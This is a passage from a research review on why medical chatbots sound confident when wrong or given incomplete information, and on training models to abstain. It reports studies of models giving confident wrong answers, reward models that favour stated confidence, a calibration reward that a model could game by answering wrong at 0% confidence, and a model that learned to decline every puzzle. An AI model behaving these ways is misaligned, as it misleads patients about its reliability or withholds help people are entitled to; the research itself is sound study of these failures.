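| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 79.8% | 97.0% | 82.8% |

The LLaMA row mistakenly lists more confident errors than total errors. By the paper's definition, LLaMA's share of wrong options should be 84.4%.

The paper concludes that commercial models are more inclined to abstain than open ones, but GPT-5 abstained less often than Mistral-7B, though the difference is not statistically significant. GPT-5 showed some sign of noticing the problem. Its average confidence fell from 81% to 69% when the right answer was removed, whereas LLaMA and Mistral became more confident. GPT-5 also gave about 23% of its wrong answers with confidence, compared with 69% for GPT-4o.

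Removing the correct option from a multiple-choice question is a poor way to simulate a patient leaving out a symptom, because the question still contains all the information needed to answer it. Suppose a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy and offers vitamin A, vitamin D, vitamin B12 and "insufficient information". The answer is vitamin C, so the accurate reply would be "none of these". A model that knows this has some reason to reject "insufficient information" as false, but it would still be wrong to choose vitamin D with 90% confidence.

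When a patient forgets to mention that a headache came on suddenly, the right answer is still among the possibilities, but the model lacks the fact that would identify it. The model has to notice that more than one possibility still fits, whereas on the exam question it has to know enough to rule out every option. A model could easily be good at one and bad at the other.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tests missing answers and missing information separately. One condition removes the right answer and adds the option "None of the other answers is correct". The other removes part of the context and adds "There is not enough information to answer this question." Claude Opus 4.8 answered 92 of 100 unaltered exam questions correctly. It chose the appropriate added option 82 times out of 100 in one condition and 80 in the other. That is far better than GPT-4o's 38%, but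 the results aren't directly comparable because Opus 4.8 is a much newer model, the added options described the problem accurately, and the prompt pointed out that one option covered missing answers or missing information.

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, used 45 invented vignettes to study a model's confidence when a case was incomplete. The model's confidence rose as the evidence pointed more clearly to one diagnosis and fell when information was missing, as a careful clinician's would. This counts against the claim that models sound equally sure whatever they are told. The test is small, though, and Nazzal found that newer GPT models were not necessarily better at showing more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

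### Questions that have no answer

Griot and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models lack the metacognition, or awareness of the limits of their own knowledge, that medical reasoning requires. Their test, MetaMedQA, has 1,373 multiple-choice questions, most adapted from the US medical licensing exam. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the test adds malformed, ambiguous and fictional questions, and every question includes the options "None of the above" and "I don't know / cannot answer".

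In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), an evaluation of a model called Jev, the correct answer is "None of the above" for 115 questions and "I don't know" for 162. Of the 162, 100 are about an organ that does not exist. The table combines figures from this evaluation with those from *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a preprint that ran the same questions on two OpenAI models.

| Model | Recognised that the right option was missing | Recognised that the question was unanswerable |
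|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard prompt | – | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o, warned in the prompt | – | 44.4% to 51.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 19.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| Jev | 53.9% | 10.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 73.9% | 8.6% |

GPT-6 Sol, the strongest model in the table on ordinary questions, answered 94.6% of the answerable ones correctly but recognised fewer than one in ten of the unanswerable ones. GPT-5.5, an older model, recognised more than half. The most likely explanation for this difference is the prompt. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* required each model to state its confidence and whether it needed more information, which hints that some questions might be faulty, whereas *Jev in Medicine* gave its models no such warning. A warning had a similar effect on GPT-4o in Griot and colleagues' own experiment. Models can apparently recognise many unanswerable questions when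 prompted to check, but they rarely check otherwise. A person with a headache is unlikely to tell the chatbot that their message may be incomplete.

This is consistent with the weak effect of the notes in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' study, because the questions there had no flaws for the models to find and gave them no way to abstain.

The scoring of unanswerable questions is also somewhat harsh. For the 100 questions about the fictional organ, Jev chose "I don't know" 10 times, "None of the above" 38 times and an ordinary option 52 times. "None of the above" is a reasonable answer to a question about an organ that does not exist, but the test marks it as wrong. These questions also involve a gap in knowledge more than missing facts about a case, since asking the patient would not help.

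### What people leave out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the information has to come from an ordinary person. Each of 1,298 adults in the UK read up to two of ten written scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, and imagined having the symptoms at home. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

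The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they normally would. The control group mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
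| Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often (the rate across all four groups was 43.0%), but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was.

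The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see where they went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, but in the other nine they apparently never did. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

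Incomplete messages explain only part of the poor results. On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario and 69% of the time in conversation, a drop of 26 points. Participants' answers were at least 34 points lower still, so more than half of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones. One participant explained a choice by writing, "the AI seemed pretty confident".

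Missing facts explain an even smaller share of the errors about where to seek care. When given the full scenario, the models chose the right level of care only 56% of the time, so a participant who gave the model every detail and followed its advice would still often have gone to the wrong place.

The two headache conversations that Andrew Bean described to NPR come from this study. According to the paper, the model sent the participant who wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room (the NPR report mentions aspirin and staying at home). The second message lacked that phrase but was still consistent with a bleed. The model could have asked how bad the pain was or how quickly it had come on, but its advice in effect treated an unmentioned symptom as absent. Models can give different answers to the same message, so one pair of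 conversations can't prove that the phrase changed the advice. The researchers call the pair an extreme case.

The study has two weaknesses as a guide to chatbots today. Participants read about symptoms they did not feel, so they may have described them less fully than real patients would, or perhaps more fully, because they could copy from a written text. The data also date from August to October 2024, so the models are about two years old and several generations out of date. OpenAI told NPR that it has since corrected some of the problems, KIOS reported. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but doubt that this will necessarily help real users. Their doubt is reasonable, because the models they tested already named the conditions almost perfectly when given the full scenario. A newer model that asked more questions and put the most important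 advice first could still do much better, but showing this would require another experiment with people.

### Cases told in stages

In a hospital, doctors learn the facts about a patient gradually. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* by presenting 29 published teaching cases in stages to 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. At each stage, the model had to choose every option that applied from a list. The first stage was the differential diagnosis (the conditions that could explain the symptoms so far), followed by the choice of tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

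The models failed most on the differential diagnosis, with failure rates often above 80%, and least on the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, said all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the relevant information. Someone who has just typed a message about a headache is at the earliest stage, where the models did worst.

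The 80% failure rate exaggerates how poorly the models did, because a model failed a question if it missed one correct option or included one wrong one. A model that judged each of 15 conditions correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get the whole list right only 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵) and fail the other 79%. A final diagnosis usually requires far fewer such judgements. In the study's own statistical model, accuracy was about 21 points lower for the differential diagnosis than for the final diagnosis, a clear gap but a much smaller one than the failure rates suggest.

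Rao and colleagues conclude that doctors preserve uncertainty while language models settle too early on a single answer. Their failure rates can't establish this, because listing too many conditions counts as a failure just as listing too few does. The researchers also did not test doctors on the same cases, and they switched off the optional reasoning settings that many current chatbots use. The models could not ask for more information either, because they received the next set of facts whatever they answered.

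### Letting the model ask

A model should do better if it can ask questions before answering, provided the questions are good. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports that in the *MediQ* experiments, simply instructing models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models often miss important evidence, ask questions that reveal little and settle on an answer too soon. Poor questions could do harm, for instance by filling the conversation with irrelevant details or by leading the model to answer as if it had investigated properly.

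A system designed to ask questions can do better. *MedClarify* (2026) describes an agent, a language model with added steps, that asks case-specific questions to distinguish between competing diagnoses. It made about 48% fewer diagnostic errors than a model that had to answer incomplete cases in one go. As a rough comparison, giving Qwen3-30B all the details cut its errors on the hardest set of *MediQ* questions by two thirds, from 42% to 14%. The models and cases differ, but the comparison suggests that good questions can recover much of what an incomplete message leaves out.

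Newer tests look more closely at the questions models ask. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) built ClinicalInquiryBench from health conversations in an OpenAI benchmark and labels follow-up questions by their importance to the diagnosis. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* also examines when a model should stop asking. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* lets models answer, request more evidence or defer, which is closer to the decision a chatbot faces than a test that allows only one of these responses.

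When a chatbot advises people at home, a question helps only if the answer could change the advice, so better diagnosis is not quite the right goal. A test of such chatbots would have to score the level of care they recommend and penalise questions that delay it. The test would also have to give credit for conditional advice, which can partly replace a question and was common in the replication of the ChatGPT Health study.

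Such a test would also need real people. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* answers a model's questions from a hidden patient file, so no question is misunderstood and no symptom is forgotten. A real person may not know whether their pain "peaked within a minute", may answer only the last of three questions, or may stop replying and go to bed. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants, the simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, whereas fewer than 34.5% of the real ones did. How well the simulated participants did in a scenario was also unrelated to how well real people did in it.

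## Why the assured manner stays the same

Chatbots usually give more urgent advice for more dangerous cases, but their stated confidence barely differs between right and wrong answers, and they rarely point out unprompted that a user's message is incomplete. Researchers have offered several explanations, and more than one could be true because they concern different stages, from the text a model first learns from to the step that turns its calculations into a written answer.

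### Plain statements in the training text

Reference works state trivial and serious facts in the same tone. "Tension headache usually responds to simple painkillers" and "bacterial meningitis can kill within hours" are both plain statements, and their grammar doesn't show that an error in the second would matter more. A model that learns to continue such text will tend to write about both illnesses in the same tone.

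Writing only one of several possible continuations also hides doubt. Suppose that after "The most likely cause is", a model gives a 70% probability to "tension headache" and 30% to "migraine". If it picks at random in those proportions, it will write "migraine" in about three conversations out of ten, and the sentence will sound as sure as it does with "tension headache".

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why such sentences can be false even if every statement in the training text is true. To write only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to tell them from invalid ones. The paper proves that a model that imitates its training text well will make errors in writing at least about twice as often as it misjudges whether a statement is valid. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow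 none. In the paper's simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An assured tone presumably follows patterns, as spelling does, so a model could copy the manner of a drug reference perfectly and still get a rarely mentioned drug interaction wrong.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of such errors on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. That system would be little help to someone with a health question, but it shows that a machine does not have to sound sure when it is wrong.

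The best evidence against this explanation comes from models that have had only the first stage of training. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares how often models use strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and weakeners, such as "I think". Models with only first-stage training used more weakeners than strengtheners, as did models trained only to follow instructions. Models trained further on human ratings used more strengtheners. If the register of the training text were the main cause, the models closest to that text should have sounded the most certain. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, though, because a plain textbook sentence can sound certain without either kind of phrase.

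### Ratings that penalise hedging

In the second stage of training, developers often use a reward model, a separate model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If answers that sound sure score higher, the chatbot will learn to sound sure whether or not it is right.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They took answers that people had preferred or rejected and added a line to each stating a random confidence level, either low (0 to 3 out of 10) or high (7 to 10). Both reward models they tested consistently scored the same answer better with a high number than with a low one, even if people had rejected the answer. When the better answer had the low number and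 the worse answer had the high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than before.

Leng and colleagues also compared two chatbots with their earlier versions on common-sense questions. Before the models were trained on preferences, their confidence ratings were fairly spread out, and afterwards most were near the top of the scale. The researchers then corrected a reward model so that it no longer favoured high confidence ratings on poor answers. Chatbots trained with it were better calibrated than chatbots trained on the same prompts with the uncorrected model, which is good evidence that the reward model was a cause of the overconfidence.

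Ratings of prose show a slightly different preference, for plain statements over emphatically confident ones. A reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* gave plain statements (like "this is a tension headache") an average score of 4.03, statements with a strengthener ("I'm certain this is a tension headache") 0.82 and statements with a weakener ("this might be a tension headache") −1.86. The human choices behind such models showed no preference for strengtheners either, only a dislike of weakeners. Chatbots usually write in plain statements. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar argument about ratings, and adds that developers can worsen the problem by using language models as graders.

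OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early sign that the second stage of training affects confidence. Two charts from the report, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, compare the probability the model gave to answer options A to D with how often those options were right. The probabilities matched the actual rates closely before reinforcement learning, the part of training that uses rewards, and much less closely after it.

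All these experiments used older models, and the chatbots and reward models that Leng and colleagues tested were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Newer models have had similar training and are often better calibrated. GPT-5's calibration error on medical exam questions was half that of GPT-4o, so training on ratings doesn't have to produce overconfidence. Some health ratings also discourage it, since OpenAI asks its physicians to note where a response may sound too confident.

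These experiments also did not compare dangerous questions with harmless ones. If raters penalise every hedge equally, hedges should disappear from answers about both strokes and tension headaches, which would explain a uniform tone. But raters might penalise hedges less when the subject is serious.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers compare models by their scores on standard tests, and most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and abstaining earns 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who are always taking an exam, and argue that this scoring is why confident errors survive the second stage of training.

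They propose deducting points for wrong answers. If the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) and the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Abstaining still scores 0, so answering is better only when its expected score is above 0. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. By choosing *t*, the tester can set the confidence above which a model should answer.

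| Confidence needed (*t*) | Penalty for an error | Average score, 25% sure | Average score, 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.50 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.50 | −1.00 |

The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the version published in *Nature* the following year. The rule has the same form as the referral threshold because both depend only on the ratio between two stakes.

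Nine of the ten popular tests that the preprint reviews mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below a reasonable answer that contains errors.

The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), added an experiment with 4,326 short factual questions. Four models answered them first in the ordinary way and then with a simple check, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree and abstains if they don't. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores, and the arrows show how they changed with the check.

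| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of three models' wrong answers and a third of Claude's. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With one point deducted for each error, all four models scored higher with the check than without it. Claude Opus 4.5 came last on accuracy partly because it already declined to answer a third of the questions.

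This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much it has shaped the chatbots people use. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI and would know how developers choose between models, but they don't document a case of a company rejecting a more cautious model because of its test scores. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, accepts that the tests do not directly cause hallucinations and says only that they set the wrong incentives.

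The argument is also a better explanation for models' failure to abstain than for their confident tone. On a multiple-choice test, "probably C" and "C" earn the same mark, so the scoring doesn't reward dropping the "probably". None of the ten tests is specifically medical, whereas OpenAI scores health answers against physicians' rubrics, which can give credit for asking a question or sending someone to a doctor.

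### Rewards that ignore the stakes

A reward that scores answers only as right or wrong penalises a mistake about a tension headache as much as a mistake about a stroke. Suppose 1,000 people have a sudden, severe headache and 30 of them have a bleed around the brain. A model that tells everyone they don't have a bleed is right 970 times, while a model that tells everyone they do is right 30 times. If missing a bleed is 99 times as bad as a needless trip to hospital, the first model causes 2,970 units of harm and the second causes 970, yet the first earns the higher reward.

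The problem is smaller when the reward depends on the level of care instead of the cause. Doctors would place all 1,000 people at the emergency level because they have already weighed the harm of a missed bleed, and a model that matched their judgement would earn the full reward. But a simple reward would penalise sending an emergency patient to a clinic the next day no more than giving someone with a sore throat an unnecessary appointment. A model trained this way might learn one general level of caution for every subject.

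The proposed penalty for errors doesn't solve this by itself, because the confidence threshold *t* is the same for every question unless someone changes it. Kalai and colleagues wrote in the preprint that an ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but that this is impractical because harm depends on the problem, the product and its users. In the *Nature* version, they give the example that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than giving a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They note that OpenAI's own guidance ranks only three outcomes, from best to worst: a right answer, no answer and a wrong answer.

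Models do respond when someone states the stakes. The researchers told the four models how they would mark errors, and the models abstained more often when they needed more confidence to answer. But they didn't adjust enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, every model without the check scored below zero, so it would have done better never to answer. In Yamin and colleagues' triage experiment, stating how bad each error would be also shifted many models' recommendations.

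The psychiatric study fits this explanation poorly. If training treated all errors alike, the chatbots should have erred roughly equally in both directions, but nearly all the errors in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* were too urgent. The researchers also worked out a rule for each chatbot that adjusted its letters while keeping their order. These rules raised accuracy on newly written messages about the same cases without causing more missed emergencies. The chatbots therefore seem to have had a steady lean towards caution, which a reward that treated all errors alike would not produce.

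The researchers speculate that this lean comes from training text full of stories about people getting worse, or from safety training after press coverage of chatbots and mental health. Their comparison of older and newer chatbots in four families gives little support to the second idea, because the share of emergencies recognised changed by between −3.6 and +7.1 percentage points. However, most of the chatbots already recognised nearly all the emergencies, so there was little room for improvement. Companies keep most details of their training rewards private, so outsiders can only infer them from the chatbots' behaviour.

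### Rare cases at the extremes

A peer reviewer suggested that ChatGPT Health did badly on very mild and very serious cases because such cases are rare in its training text. Ramaswamy and colleagues adopted this as a possible explanation and sensibly concluded that testers should include plenty of extreme cases, but they didn't examine any training text.

Rare illnesses can still be written about often. Textbooks, newspapers and first-aid leaflets regularly cover strokes, meningitis and anaphylaxis, which may be why ChatGPT Health never missed them. It is more plausible that text is scarce for a particular form of an illness than for the illness as a whole. For example, there may well be few descriptions of an asthma attack in which the patient can still speak in full sentences but has slightly raised carbon dioxide, which would leave the chatbot little to learn from.

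Rarity explains the mild cases poorly too. Among responses to stay-at-home cases, adding test results and examination findings cut the share that were too urgent by 61 percentage points. The cases were just as mild with the extra information, so the chatbot's caution must have come largely from what the shorter messages left out. The errors also varied between subjects. ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 31 of 32 responses about the digestive system and made no mistakes on the hormone cases that had a single correct level of urgency. With so few scenarios in each subject, the content of a particular case may matter more than how urgent it is.

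The psychiatric chatbots, by contrast, did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week. Clinicians also agreed less about the middle levels, but the chatbots still did worst on the second-lowest level when the researchers counted only cases with a clear majority among clinicians. So researchers have used training text to explain two opposite results, attributing one to too few serious cases in the text and the other to too many stories of people deteriorating.

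### Judgement that does not reach the answer

A model might have a usable internal signal of danger or doubt that its ordinary reply does not convey. There is fairly good evidence that this happens with doubt. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could assess their own answers. In all nine models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested, token probability separated right from wrong medical answers better than stated confidence did. GPT-4o also recognised far more unanswerable medical questions when the prompt warned it about them.

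Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for a similar signal of danger. They studied Gemma 3 in two sizes (4 and 12 billion parameters) and Qwen3-8B, three models whose internal calculations outsiders can inspect. These models turn each token of a message into a list of numbers, 2,560 of them in the smaller Gemma, and update the list layer by layer. The individual numbers mean little to a person, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that translates each list into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature tends to respond to one kind of content. In each layer they studied, the researchers picked three features that responded to medical text but rarely to anything else.

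They then gave the models the 60 ChatGPT Health cases as patient-style messages. In one condition, the message ended with an instruction to answer with a letter from A to D, and in the other, the models could answer freely. The three medical features were active on the patient's story in both conditions. At the last token before the model chose its letter, all three were inactive in all 60 cases. The features that most affected the choice at that point were ones that had responded most strongly to the multiple-choice instructions.

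Medical features show only that the text is about medicine, so the researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. The table gives the probe's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Patient's story (letter / free text) | Just before answering (letter / free text) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
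| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

The probe could identify urgency almost perfectly from the story, but less well just before the answer. The drop was not statistically significant for the smaller Gemma.

The smaller Gemma shows most clearly how answering by letter can hide a model's correct judgement. It chose an acceptable level in 55.0% of cases when it had to pick a letter and 71.7% when it answered in free text. In 14 cases, it picked B when the correct level was C, but gave the correct level in free text. When the researchers assigned the same four options to different letters, its accuracy rose to 69.8%, so much of the loss came from how the options were lettered.

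These results support only limited conclusions. The urgency signal faded about as much before free-text answers as before lettered ones, so the multiple-choice format can't be what weakened it. The near-identical scores on the patient's story are weaker evidence than they appear, because a model of this kind reads from left to right and an instruction placed after the story cannot change how the model processed it. The 60 cases are also 30 patients described in two ways. When the researchers held out one case to test the probe, the other description of the same patient remained in the training data, which may have inflated the scores.

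A failed probe doesn't prove the information is gone, either. The probe performed at chance just before Qwen answered, yet Qwen chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases. Always choosing C would have been acceptable in at most 67%. Some information about urgency probably reached the answer by a route the probe could not detect.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause. When they altered the features that differed between the formats, at most 2 of the 60 answers changed. They also describe an experiment on an earlier Qwen model, in which Basu and colleagues (2026) found a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model's internal state contained and how the model acted on it. Four interventions on the model did not reliably close that gap.

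These findings may not apply to the much larger models behind popular chatbots. Even among these three, the lettered format hurt the smaller Gemma but helped the larger one, whose accuracy was 81.7% by letter and 71.7% in free text. Outsiders cannot inspect the internal calculations of ChatGPT or Claude in this way, and the chatbots' written explanations are a poor substitute. Still, ChatGPT Health's explanations for the asthma case mentioned the warning sign and then argued that it was not serious enough, which looks more like poor judgement than a failure to express good judgement.

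### Which explanations have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for ratings as a cause. Researchers found that changing only an answer's stated confidence changed its reward, and that correcting the reward model improved calibration. These results came from small models in 2024 and may not hold for today's chatbots, whose developers have had time to respond.

The explanation that models form judgements they don't express ranks second, at least for uncertainty, where the evidence covers many models and several methods. For judgements of danger, the evidence is much weaker and comes mainly from a few small models. This explanation is compatible with the first, because a model that loses reward for every hedge would learn to leave its doubts out of its answers.

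The grading argument ranks third. Its mathematics is sound and the incentive is real, but the link to any particular chatbot's behaviour is inferred. The lack of a term for consequences in the rewards ranks below it, because the psychiatric chatbots erred so heavily towards caution. It may still help to explain why confidence stays level when the stakes rise, but testing this would require access to the rewards.

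The assured manner could plausibly begin with the tone of the training text, but models hedged more before they were trained on ratings than afterwards. The rarity of extreme cases is the explanation with the weakest support, because two similar studies found opposite patterns and neither examined the models' training data.

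## Training and testing abstention

If a chatbot sounds sure of everything because its training rewarded it for sounding sure, developers could change the reward. Research groups have done this with small models, which then withheld many of their wrong answers and some right ones. But even a guaranteed limit on the overall error rate may not protect the few people whose questions involve an emergency.

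### Learning from "I don't know" examples

The simplest way to teach a model to abstain is to train it on examples. A developer asks it thousands of questions with known answers, finds the ones it gets wrong, and writes "I don't know" as the correct reply to those. The developer then trains the model on the whole set, which teaches it to decline questions that resemble the ones it got wrong.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method from 2022, in which Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state how likely its answer was to be right, using its actual accuracy as the target.

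Both methods use labels that can go out of date. If later training teaches the model the right dose of a drug, an old example may still train it to decline the question. Reinforcement learning largely avoids this, because it scores each new answer as the model produces it.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

The usual reward for training a model to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model expresses. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and used this reward:

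reward = correctness − (*q* − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with a stated confidence of 90% scores 1 − (0.9 − 1)² = 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence scores 0 − (0.9 − 0)² = −0.81. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 20% scores −0.04.

The model cannot increase its average reward by exaggerating its confidence. If its answer has a probability *p* of being right and it reports a confidence of *q*, its average reward is 2*pq* − *q*², which equals *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². This is largest when *q* = *p*. For example, if an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 when the model reports 70% and 0.40 when it reports 100%. Since the average reward for accurate confidence is *p*², the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

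The Brier score is the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Some earlier methods rewarded calibration alone, so a model could earn a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty can cause the same problem even when the reward includes correctness. For example, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong would earn 0.

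In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third. The questions with missing paragraphs are a little like messages in which a patient leaves something out.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on six other datasets |
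|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. For the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, a prompt to analyse its uncertainty reduced the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

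The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar questions. A calibration error of 0.21 means that stated confidence and accuracy still differ by 21 percentage points on average. The researchers also found that the model could be highly confident in several contradictory answers to the same question. None of the questions were medical.

Even when a model's confidence is accurate, a developer still has to choose a cut-off below which the chatbot withholds its answer. This helps with health questions because the developer can set a higher cut-off for chest pain than for dry skin without retraining the model.

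### Rewarding the model for not answering

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, directly trained models to abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, a penalty set by the developer. Kalai and colleagues proposed a penalty for guessing of the same form. When λ is 10, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the answer is more than about 91% likely to be right.

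Researchers judge a model that can abstain by its coverage (the share of questions it answers) and its selective risk (the error rate among those answers). Either number can mislead on its own. For example, a model that answers only one easy question in a thousand, and answers it correctly, has a selective risk of zero.

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among answered questions (risk) against the share of questions answered (coverage). Researchers start with the answers the model is most confident in and gradually add the less confident ones. If confidence is informative, the risk starts low and rises to the overall error rate at full coverage. The curve is roughly flat when confidence is unrelated to accuracy, because abstaining then removes the same proportion of right and wrong answers.

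Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on difficult maths problems, one for each penalty. The table combines their published results with figures calculated from them.

| Penalty for an error (λ) | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 100% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 94% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 65.6% | 4.2% |

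Over 1,000 problems, the mild penalty removed about 50 wrong answers and only 10 right ones. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed another 35 wrong answers but also nearly 250 right ones, or about seven right answers for each error avoided.

High penalties can also make training fail. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 10 temporarily declined 97% of the easy puzzles before it recovered. With a penalty of 20, it learned to decline every puzzle. The paper suggests a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, five times the level at which this small model stopped answering. A more accurate model might keep answering under a higher penalty because it would gain from more right answers.

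Stating the penalty in the prompt would be easier than training a new model, but it had little effect in this study. The researchers gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, questions on maths, science and medicine, and told them they would lose up to 100 points for an error. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment responded more strongly, perhaps because the questions had short factual answers, which may make it easier for a model to detect that it lacks the answer.

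Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to adjust to any penalty stated in the prompt, but changing the penalty had only a weak effect. This is a serious limitation for a general health chatbot, which would need a higher penalty for questions about strokes than for questions about colds.

A system can use a model's abstention as a signal to pass the question on. When the most cautious maths model abstained, the researchers passed the problem to progressively less cautious ones. The combined system got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. A health service could pass the question to a clinician rather than another model.

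### Medical versions

Several groups have applied these methods to medicine. Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and reported the same trade-off between coverage and errors. The trade-off also held for questions from the US medical licensing exam, which they had not used in training.

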